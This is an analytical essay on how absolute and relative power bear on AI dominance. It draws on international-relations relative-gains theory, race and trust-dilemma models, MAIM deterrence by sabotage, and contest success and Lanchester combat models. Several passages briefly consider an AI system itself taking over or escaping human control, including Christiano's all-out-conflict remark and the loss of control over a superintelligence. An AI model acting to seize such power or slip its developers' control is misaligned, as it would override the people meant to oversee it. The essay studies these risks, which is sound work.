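# Absolute and relative power in judging AI dominance

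## What absolute and relative power mean

Debates about AI dominance concern the possibility that one AI system, or the company or state that controls it, could impose its will on everybody else. We can judge how close an actor is to that position by what it can do, or by how it compares with its competitors, who are usually improving too. These two standards can lead to conflicting answers even when nobody disputes the facts, and people who argue about AI and world power often switch between them without noticing.

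An AI system from some way in the future might be far better than any human team at breaking into computers, designing weapons and planning campaigns. If it existed today, it might overpower everyone. In its own time, it would probably dominate nobody, even with the same abilities, if several other actors had systems only a few months behind it. Those systems would already have searched their owners' software for security holes and designed weapons nearly as good.

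Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected something like this in a comment on KatjaGrace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He wrote that a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world as it then stood, because the world was completely unprepared. He would be quite surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible.

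*Absolute capability* is what an actor can do, measured against a task or standard that does not change when rivals improve. *Relative power* is an actor's standing against particular competitors, stated as a ratio, difference or share. The future system has the same absolute capability in both worlds but very different relative power.

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. Training is the process of building the system, in which software uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model performs well. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A system's benchmark score is an absolute measure because it doesn't depend on what anyone else builds, while its rank among other systems is a relative one.

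Compute can be used to measure either absolute or relative power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, ties a nation's power to its total computing capability in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion arithmetic operations per second). This is an absolute quantity, and a government could try to raise it regardless of what other nations have. But once decision-makers in the model start to watch their adversaries' relative AI power, arms races may follow, and a nation may have reason to obstruct a rival's growth as well as pursue its own.

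### One level ahead or fifteen

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) turn the opening example into an argument against the view that a state, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. They define AGI as AI agents at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

Suppose today's best AI is at capability level 1 and will lead to level 2, then level 3, and so on. Advocates of racing seem to imagine some level N at which AI lets its owner dominate anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that there may be no level at which a one-level lead is enough. The owner of a very advanced AI could plausibly dominate competitors who have only today's AI but fail to dominate those slightly behind. For example, dominance might require level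 30 while everyone else is at level 15.

The value of a small lead depends on which picture is right. If a lead of one step is enough for dominance, then holding it briefly at the right moment decides who dominates, and it makes sense to sacrifice a lot for it. If dominance takes a lead of fifteen steps, reaching level 30 first is worth much less when somebody else is at level 29.

The argument establishes only a possibility, because nobody has said how big a level is. If levels are far enough apart, N against N−1 is as lopsided as 30 against 15. The outcome depends on how smoothly military usefulness rises with AI capability, and how far apart the competitors are as it rises. On the first question, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on earlier work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied the history of general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI advances would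 quickly lead to military dominance. On this view, military strength mainly depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which a capable AI model does not by itself provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added in 2025 that robotics was advancing comparatively slowly, which is the part of their case most likely to become outdated.

One objection is that in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI systems, a leader might pass through many levels before the follower has moved at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid process also makes it more likely that no human group stays in control of the leading systems, in which case no state or company holds the advantage. This is a fair reply to a government that hopes to win, but it doesn't address the worry that the AI itself will be the dominant actor.

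*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposing view the "dominance doctrine". This doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest humans in all domains, gains overwhelming power over all others. Its reasoning is comparative, even though superintelligence sounds like an absolute threshold. Once AI systems do the AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest keeps growing, and the leader ends up with weapons and defences that its rivals lack. A believer in the doctrine can therefore accept that dominance takes a large gap, but disputes that the gap will stay small.

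In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation about rival AI systems, Wu (2022) had already denied that an absolute point of decisive capacity must exist. Wu adds two considerations that the capability levels leave out. A gap must last long enough for the leader to use it, since taking over a rival's systems takes time and the rival will be looking for a way to resist. The rival also needs only enough technology to block a takeover, which usually takes less time to acquire than the technology to carry one out.

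Rivals can also combine. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 AI Impacts essay by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, responds to sceptics who argue that other projects will always have AI "only slightly less powerful" and that coalitions will form to offset the frontrunner's technology. If coalitions do form, the leader has to be compared with all its opponents together, which is a much harder standard than beating the runner-up.

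### Ratio, difference and share

"Further ahead" is ambiguous even when we use a relative measure. In the invented figures below, A and B are competitors, and the numbers could be units of compute.

| | A | B | Everyone else | Ratio, A to B | Difference, A minus B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 5 | 25% |
| Later | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1.5 | 10 | 30% |
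| Later still | 60 | 30 | 210 | 2.0 | 30 | 20% |

Every actor grows throughout. Between the first two rows, A's lead over B shrinks as a ratio but doubles as a difference, while A's share of the total rises. Between the last two rows, the ratio recovers and the difference triples, but A's share falls to its lowest point because third parties have grown faster than either A or B. At nearly any stage, an analyst could honestly report either that A was pulling ahead or that A was slipping. The third column matters here because ratio and share would always move together if there were only two actors.

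The size of a lead also depends on the scale used to measure it. If each capability level takes ten times the compute of the one before, an actor who stays one level ahead always has ten times the follower's compute, but the difference in compute grows tenfold with each level. The levels only show order, so level 30 is not "twice" level 15 in any useful sense. Measuring a lead in time, as the months a follower needs to reach the leader's present position, avoids some of these problems.

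A share also depends on what goes in the denominator. One example in the discussion of the 2014 reading-group post was a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Yet a thousandfold gain is enormous by any fixed standard. Another commenter objected that a project does not need half the world economy if it can outmatch some well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Both points seem right, so a share is not very informative until someone specifies what has to be controlled.

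A difference is the natural measure when the subject is who can do what. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses one in a model of whether developers should release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. The paper defines a "capability moat" as the gap between what a privileged actor can do and what a poorly resourced one can. If a capability has usefulness *q* to both groups, the expected moat while the weights stay restricted is

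*q* × (*P*₁ − *P*₂)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances that the privileged and the constrained group have found a substitute by a given date. Put in 90% and 30%, and the moat is 0.6*q*. Releasing the weights to everyone would add 0.7*q* to the constrained group and only 0.1*q* to the privileged one, which closes the moat. It also means that both groups can now do more, including more harm. Someone who cares about the gap will like the release better than someone who cares about the total, and the formula cannot tell them which of them to be.

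Mateusz notes in *counter considerations on ai arms races* that a race may leave both sides worse off in absolute terms, even if one of them ends with more power over the other than it had at the start.

None of these measures shows how much a lead is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the size of a lead from its value in a game between two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. One variable, the capability gap, starts at zero when the states are equal, has no upper limit, and determines each side's chance of winning. Another, from 0 to 1, sets how much better it is to win than to lose. The model also includes the cost of losing control over a superintelligence, which would harm both states regardless of which was ahead. If that cost is high enough compared with the value of winning, pausing is in the interest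 of both.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead in AI could at most give its holder control of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to describe technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

The definition doesn't specify a technology or a level of capability, because what suffices depends on what rivals can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough. An armoured division with plenty of fuel, for example, would have had no equal then but would be one of many today. For the same reason, two independent rivals could hardly both hold a decisive strategic advantage, except in the unusual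 case where whichever struck first would win.

The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it, and may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a definition from another researcher's forthcoming work that includes this lasting security. Under that definition, a dominant actor can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. This test is stricter because it also compares the leader with the rivals of later decades. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that AI will make such a position possible.

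Patell and Guest also give an example of how a fixed amount can matter less as circumstances change. A state might put money at stake to persuade others that it will not abuse its power. If AI then brings massive economic growth, a sum that looks very large today may look trivial by the time the promise matters.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale finds Bostrom's wording too broad to apply and proposes a working test. An actor has the advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. The actor must also plausibly be willing to do this. For example, a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few might be an option for a terrorist group, but it is not one for a democratic nation.

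Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so, which seems better for judging power. A change of government can alter a state's willingness overnight without changing its arsenal. Pimpale's version is more useful for forecasting what will happen.

### Whose power

The actor may be an AI system, a company or a state, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. The early American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a standard example of a near-decisive advantage. KatjaGrace remarked in the same 2014 discussion that the United States might have dominated the world through that monopoly, but that it would have been hard for any small group within the project to do so. The relevant rivals also depend on the actor. A company may be far ahead of every other company and still be weak compared with its own country's government, and an AI system acting for itself would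 have to contend with its developer before any outside rivals.

These actors are not always clearly separate, so each argument below names the one it concerns. Patell and Guest write mainly about the American government, although companies are building the most capable systems. They argue that the government can buy what companies make and may grow closer to them. Foreign governments may also assume that a company and its government are closer than they are. Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

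Relative power seems to decide most contests, but some capabilities may be dangerous no matter what rivals have. This leaves open which standard predicts who can dominate. It is also unclear whether the gaps between actors close or widen when AI improves for everyone.

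## Why states care about relative gains

Long before anyone applied absolute and relative standards to AI, scholars of international relations debated whether two states would make a deal that benefits both but helps one more than the other. A state's *relative gains* are how much more or less it gains than its rival. A state that considers only its own gain will take the deal, while one that also considers relative gains may turn it down. An agreement to slow AI development or share its benefits could fail for the same reason.

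Both camps in the debate start from "anarchy", meaning that no authority above states can enforce their promises or protect them from each other. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of structural realism, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that under anarchy a state that feels insecure has to ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that gains twice as much might use the surplus to damage or destroy it. This concern can arise even when neither state is hostile, because neither can be sure what the other will want later.

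Liberal institutionalists, most prominently Robert Keohane, accepted anarchy and self-interest but denied that these justified so much pessimism about cooperation. They often reasoned from the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating ("defecting") whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the players expect to keep meeting, each can punish cheating by withdrawing cooperation later, so it may be in both players' interest to keep their word. International institutions help by providing information and making commitments more credible.

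On this account, states mostly pursue their own gain. Keohane expected concern about relative gains to hinder cooperation only where states compete for "positional goods" such as status. Charles Lipson, from the same school, expected it to matter only in security relationships, which would include much of AI policy.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that the liberals had misunderstood the realists. Cheating was only one obstacle. A state might refuse even a deal that both sides were certain to honour, for fear that its partner would come out stronger. He expressed this as a utility function, a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

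*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

A state's utility from a deal is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to state A and 5 to state B. A's utility is then 3 − 2*k*. If A doesn't care about the gap, *k* is 0 and its utility is the full 3. Its utility falls to 1 at *k* = 1 and to 0 at *k* = 1.5. Above 1.5, A refuses the deal even though it would gain 3 from it. B's utility is 5 + 2*k*, so the more B cares about the gap, the more it wants the deal.

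In general, A refuses when *k* is greater than *V*/(*W* − *V*). This threshold depends only on the ratio of the gains, so it is the same for a deal worth 300 to A and 500 to B as for one worth 3 and 5. Making the deal larger therefore helps only if *k* falls as both sides grow richer. Changing the split has a larger effect. If B pays A 0.5 in the smaller deal, the gains become 3.5 and 4.5, and the threshold rises from 1.5 to 3.5.

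Grieco expected *k* to vary with the relationship but to stay above zero even between allies. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that all of them fear others getting ahead, though only some want to get ahead themselves. The formula doesn't quite fit this description, because a gap in A's favour raises A's utility by as much as an equal gap against A lowers it.

Some of his evidence came from economic dealings among friendly rich countries, where realism should be least likely to hold. Studies he cited suggest that Europe's Economic and Monetary Union broke down in 1972–76 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Its successor, the European Monetary System, attracted Italy and Ireland with special subsidies. These episodes fit the formula, but they would also fit states with a *k* of zero, since any government will hold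 out for better terms if it thinks it can get them.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that the formula can contradict the theory it was meant to express. Grieco had written that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain more, even if that means giving up large absolute gains. But if a deal is worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, and *k* is 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it joins even though its partner gains more.

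Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored the status quo, meaning what a state can expect without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance that helps its ally far more than itself. Likewise, a government that dislikes the terms of an AI agreement has to compare them with what would happen without one, which may be a race it fears more.

### Two states or many

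Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, assumed for the sake of argument that states seek relative gains and worked out what would follow. He found that the realists were largely right about two states. If both care only about the gap between their gains, they have nothing to agree on, because one side's gain is the other's loss, and if they care mostly about the gap, they face a prisoner's dilemma. But relative gains made much less difference when the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms, and even less when there were more than two competitors.

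A small extension of Grieco's formula shows roughly how a third state can make cooperation easier. Suppose A gains 3 and B gains 5 from their deal, while state C stays outside and gains nothing. If A compares itself with the average of its two rivals, its gain of 3 exceeds their average of 2.5, so it now accepts the deal whatever its *k*. B still gains 2 more than A, but A gains 3 more than C.

The result depends on A fearing B and C equally. If B accounts for 80% of A's worries, the weighted average is 4, and A refuses once *k* exceeds 3. The effect of relative gains therefore depends on how many rivals a state seriously fears, which may be far fewer than the number that exist. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom if only a few states matter most.

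### Where the sensitivity comes from

Powell (1991) argues in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that both schools mistakenly built their conclusions into their assumptions about what states want. In his model, states care only about maximizing their own gains over time. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could later use it against them in a war without suffering unacceptable losses. If war would be too destructive, the gap is harmless and they can cooperate.

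As an invented example, suppose A and B again gain 3 and 5, and B could use its advantage of 2 to seize 4 from A in a war. If B's losses in the war would exceed 4, B does not attack and A keeps its 3. If they would be less than 4, B attacks and A ends up with −1, so A should have refused the deal. A cares only about its own total in both cases, but an observer using Grieco's formula would conclude that A had a *k* of 2 when B's losses would be small and a *k* of 0 when they would be large.

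*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's 2025 blog post, explains Powell's complaint with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopolist or one of a thousand competitors, and that its behaviour differs because its circumstances differ. According to the post, the debate had mistaken effects for causes, since concern for relative gains results from the security environment and needs explaining.

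Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated relative gains in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco charged that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with an additional proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had criticized. Powell replied by discussing what theorists gain by varying their assumptions about preferences or about constraints.

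Neither reply fully refutes Grieco. A proof about numbers doesn't show how many rivals a particular government fears, and states may well resent a gap for reasons other than war. A year later, Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, suggested keeping the formula as a "reduced form", a shorthand for the results of a fuller model, as long as nobody claims that every state's utility must contain a separate term for relative gains. This seems the most useful reading for AI, because it replaces an unobservable attitude with questions about what a state could do to its rival with an AI lead and what it would have to give up to do so.

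### How many rivals an AI leader has

Models of AI competition between states usually have two players. World politics has more than two powers, but Roussel and colleagues defend the two-player assumption because superintelligence would require an immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. If they are right, the United States and China are close to Snidal's two-state case, where concern about relative gains most hinders cooperation.

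Rivalries are more complicated when companies are the competitors. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes games in which people played out AI races. These included races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A company could therefore have several rivals at home while its government considers only one country abroad a rival.

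More competitors may not make restraint easier. Snidal's result makes sense for something like a trade deal, in which members gain and outsiders don't. But if some states pause AI development, the outsiders catch up. They also share any safety the pause brings, since a disaster avoided is avoided for everyone. A research project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, claims that Snidal's conclusions fail for such public goods when there are many states that care about both absolute and relative gains. Adding competitors could therefore make it easier to reach a deal to share AI technology but harder to reach one to pause its development.

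### Whether a lead could be used

Powell's condition is harder to assess. An AI lead could consist of better products or of working weapons. A rival might resent better products but has little to fear from them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two military cases. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at the leader's mercy.

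The first case matters for Powell's argument because it lets a state use a lead at less risk to itself. The threat of nuclear retaliation may deter conquest without deterring every kind of coercion. States could then have good reason to watch the gap between them well before any of them was near a decisive strategic advantage.

On the other side, Mateusz points out that the United States was by all measures more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet its great advantage in resources and weapons did not let it impose the political outcome it wanted in any of them. These wars are good reason not to assume that a stronger state can control a weaker one. They are weaker evidence that a state can ignore a rival's lead, because the weaker side suffered terribly in each war, and a government deciding whether to fear a rival will consider that too.

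### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper gives each side a security utility of

*U* = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ

where *m*ᵢ is its own AI capability, *m*ⱼ is its opponent's, and *ψ* is a "rivalry coefficient". This is close to Grieco's formula. Dividing his by 1 + *k* gives *V* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*W*, so a *k* of 1.5 corresponds to a *ψ* of 0.6.

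In this model, safety work slows capability growth, so each side cuts it to the minimum. A state would cut safety just as far without rivalry (*ψ* = 0), because its own safety work doesn't change its opponent's capability and the formula subtracts nothing for a disaster. The paper leaves disaster out on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate risk while misalignment is a prospective one. The result therefore depends on whether governments share that view.

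Katzke and Futerman (2024) bring the risk of disaster back into the analysis in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, for reasons that arise at successive stages.

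Rivals who foresee the project's consequences have reason to attack it before it is finished. They may steal the work and keep pace, but security that keeps spies out makes military action more tempting. If the project succeeds, its owner may lose control of a system that is assumed to be able to defeat the world's armies. Because rivals could match gradual progress, such an advantage requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a system that stays under control would give a few people overwhelming power inside their own country, which could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

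Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*. In this game each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect only if the other defects. Their illustrative payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, it gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by building. If A is sure that B will build, it gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back, so it builds. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, and A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A gives that a probability of *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and building is worth 1 + *p*, so A should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 1/2.

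This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to monitor than most military AI, because it would need huge data centres that can be seen from outside and told apart from most civilian work. They concede this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or need much less computing power.

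The result depends on how much states care about the gap. Under Grieco's formula, the table's payoffs make building alone worth 2 + 2*k* to A, while mutual restraint is still worth 10 because there is no gap. Once *k* exceeds 4, A prefers to build even if it is certain that B won't, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are supposed to include security already, so adding *k* may count the same fear twice. Still, the argument holds only if the shared dangers outweigh the attraction of being the only state with superintelligence, and the table can't establish that they do because its numbers are invented.

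One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how the argument can fail. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state that wants only to survive will build, despite the risk to humanity, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections brought the chance of China building below 10%, the same state would not build.

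Roussel and colleagues object more broadly that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations in their game between two states that can race or pause. When a catastrophe looks bad enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. When they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In the remaining situation, the leader pauses and the follower races on, hoping to overtake. The conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore least secure when the two states are nearly level.

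Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar result in a model of two firms choosing how fast to develop AI. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or follow a pacing strategy, in which a firm that gets far enough ahead stops and lets its rival catch up, even though this weakens its relative position. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is.

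Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model can lose profits to each other but cannot attack each other, which probably makes restraint look easier than it would be between states.

### Sabotaging a rival's bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues share nearly the same fears as Katzke and Futerman but expect threats, rather than trust, to restrain states. In their view, states seek to preserve their relative power because nobody else guarantees their safety. A rival's rush to superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. They conclude that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will disable a threatening project before it is finished. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear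 age.

A state could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs poorly. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think these attacks would be hard to defend against, because data centres above ground have no protection from hypersonic missiles and building them deep underground could take three to five times as long. If every state knows this, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance, so none should attempt one.

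To maintain the standoff, states have to understand which response each act will bring, or one side may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility is complying.

Detection looks like the weakest point of deterrence by sabotage. The threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance only if the rival can see the bid in time, and a developer may not have released its best systems. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. The same delay would weaken the threat of sabotage. If the gap grew a little every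 month, it would also be hard to say how large a disadvantage should trigger an attack.

Sabotage may also start the war it is meant to prevent. In a later article, *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war, including preventive war by a state that expects to be weaker later. The rising state might promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. An AI project that could produce a decisive advantage within months would be an extreme example of such a shift. Katzke and Futerman accordingly list attacks on AI projects first among the dangers of a race, and note that the runners-up in Gruetzemacher's games regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

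History partly supports both expectations. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China got the bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm covertly sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Fear of a rival's rise has sometimes led to sabotage and sometimes only to plans for it, so a leader in AI could not be sure that rivals would stop it.

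Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation could support each other. The threat of sabotage might slow everyone down, and cooperation would help them solve more of the technical and social problems in each year gained.

### Ahead of the rival and worse off

A race that leaves both sides worse off can still look like a success to the one that ends up ahead. Suppose it lowers A's payoff by 2 and B's by 6, because of wasted spending, sabotage and a greater risk of disaster. Under Grieco's formula, A's utility is −2 + 4*k*, where *k* is A's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. This is positive for any *k* above 0.5, so even a state with a modest sensitivity to gaps would prefer to have raced.

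On Powell's reading, that judgement makes sense only if A can later turn its new lead into something worth more than the 2 it gave up. Mateusz describes leads that might not meet this condition. The United States could become strong enough to be sure of eventually winning a war against China and its partners, but only with sizeable losses. Or it could gain a better bargaining position and still have to compromise to get what it wants.

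## How much superiority it takes to win

Whether a state should fear a rival's lead in AI depends on what the rival could do with it. A slight edge nearly decides some contests, while in others a side with several times its opponent's resources still can't win. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' strengths or efforts. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists use these functions to study tournaments and sports as well as conflict.

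### Ratios and differences

The traditional formula, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, depends only on the ratio of the two strengths. If one side has strength *x* and the other has strength *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *x*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage in strength affects the chance of winning. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three when *m* is 1, and eight times in nine when *m* is 3.

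Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the strengths instead:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *y*)))

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k* sets how much each unit of advantage counts. The two forms give similar answers for strengths of 110 and 100, but not once both sides have grown:

| Strengths of leader and follower | Leader's chance, ratio form (*m* = 1) | Leader's chance, difference form (*k* = 0.02) |
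|---|---|---|
| 110 and 100 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,100 and 1,000 | 52% | 88% |
| 1,050 and 1,000 | 51% | 73% |

Between the first two rows, both sides become ten times as strong. The ratio form leaves the odds unchanged for any *m*. The difference form raises the leader's chance from about 55% to 88%, because the lead has grown from 10 to 100. The leader is 10% stronger than the follower in the first row and only 5% stronger in the last, but under the difference form it is much more likely to win in the last row. If AI conflict followed the difference form, general progress could bring one actor close to dominance even while its rivals were catching up in relative terms.

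This result depends on *k* staying at 0.02 as the contest grows. If *k* fell to 0.002 when both sides became ten times as strong, the leader's chance of winning would remain 55%. With a fixed *k*, ten extra drones help as much in a battle between fleets of a thousand as between fleets of a hundred, which seems doubtful in most kinds of fighting.

The choice between the forms also depends on the unit of strength. The ratio form is the same as the difference form applied to the logarithms of the strengths. Suppose again that each level of AI capability takes ten times the compute of the one before. Someone who thinks a one-level lead is worth the same at every level is then using the difference form if strength is measured in levels, and the ratio form if it is measured in compute. Two analysts could therefore appear to disagree about the form when they are only measuring strength differently.

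Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit fighting under nearly ideal conditions, where the battlefield is uniform, both sides have full information, and weapons stay effective. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He applied the same reasoning to lawsuits and political campaigns. A cyberattack on networks that the attacker has already mapped may be close to the ratio case. Controlling a large country against the will of its people looks more like the difference case.

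The forms also give different results for a side that doesn't fight. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to an opponent with any strength at all. Under the difference form with *k* at 0.02, it still has a 12% chance of winning against an opponent with a strength of 100. Hirshleifer explains this by saying that even an unopposed victor has trouble finding and extracting all the spoils. But against an opponent with a strength of 1,000, its chance is practically zero. Hiding the spoils would have to stop working as the opponent grew stronger, which is another reason to doubt that *k* stays fixed.

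For the same reason, peace is harder to sustain under the ratio form. If neither side has any weapons, the first to acquire even one raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference form, a small effort brings only a small advantage. With *k* at 0.04 and a prize worth 100, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth about 1, the same as the cost of the effort, so neither side gains by arming.

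One side may also choose not to fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 and takes 93% of the prize, while the other spends nothing and keeps 7%. Winning in such a case depends on how much each side wants the prize as well as on its capabilities.

### Numbers against quality

An AI leader might have better weapons but fewer of them. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle that can be used to compare the two advantages. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result from two equations:

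d*R*/d*t* = −*gG*

d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

*R* and *G* are the numbers of red and green units still fighting. Each green unit destroys *g* red units per unit of time, and each red unit destroys *r* green ones. Dividing one side's loss rate by the other's and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant. If this quantity is positive at the start, green runs out of units first and red wins.

A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, which is Lanchester's *square law*. Numbers matter so much because extra units do more shooting and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to fight on equal terms.

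In MacKay's example, the red side has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is greater than 3, and half of its force survives. If green can split the red force in two and fight the halves one at a time, green wins with nearly 60% of its force left.

This matters for coalitions against an AI leader. Suppose ten rivals each have one unit of force, and the leader's units are no better than theirs. The leader needs more than 10 units to beat them together, but only about 3.2 (the square root of 10) to beat them one at a time. A leader far too weak to beat a united coalition could still defeat its members separately if they were slow to help each other.

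Lanchester also described fighting in which numbers matter less. In hand-to-hand combat, or when artillery fires blindly into an area, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, not by their square. Under this *linear law*, a side outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match its opponent. MacKay shows that something like this law can also hold early in a battle between a small, technologically superior force and a large one, because the superior units always have plenty of targets while the larger side can't use its advantage in numbers.

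Hirshleifer treats the square law as an extreme case of the ratio form, in which *m* is infinite and the side with the stronger force, adjusted for quality, is certain to win. Multiplying both sides' numbers by ten still doesn't change the winner. But the law makes it risky to rely on better AI alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons would matter even more if strength grew with the square of numbers.

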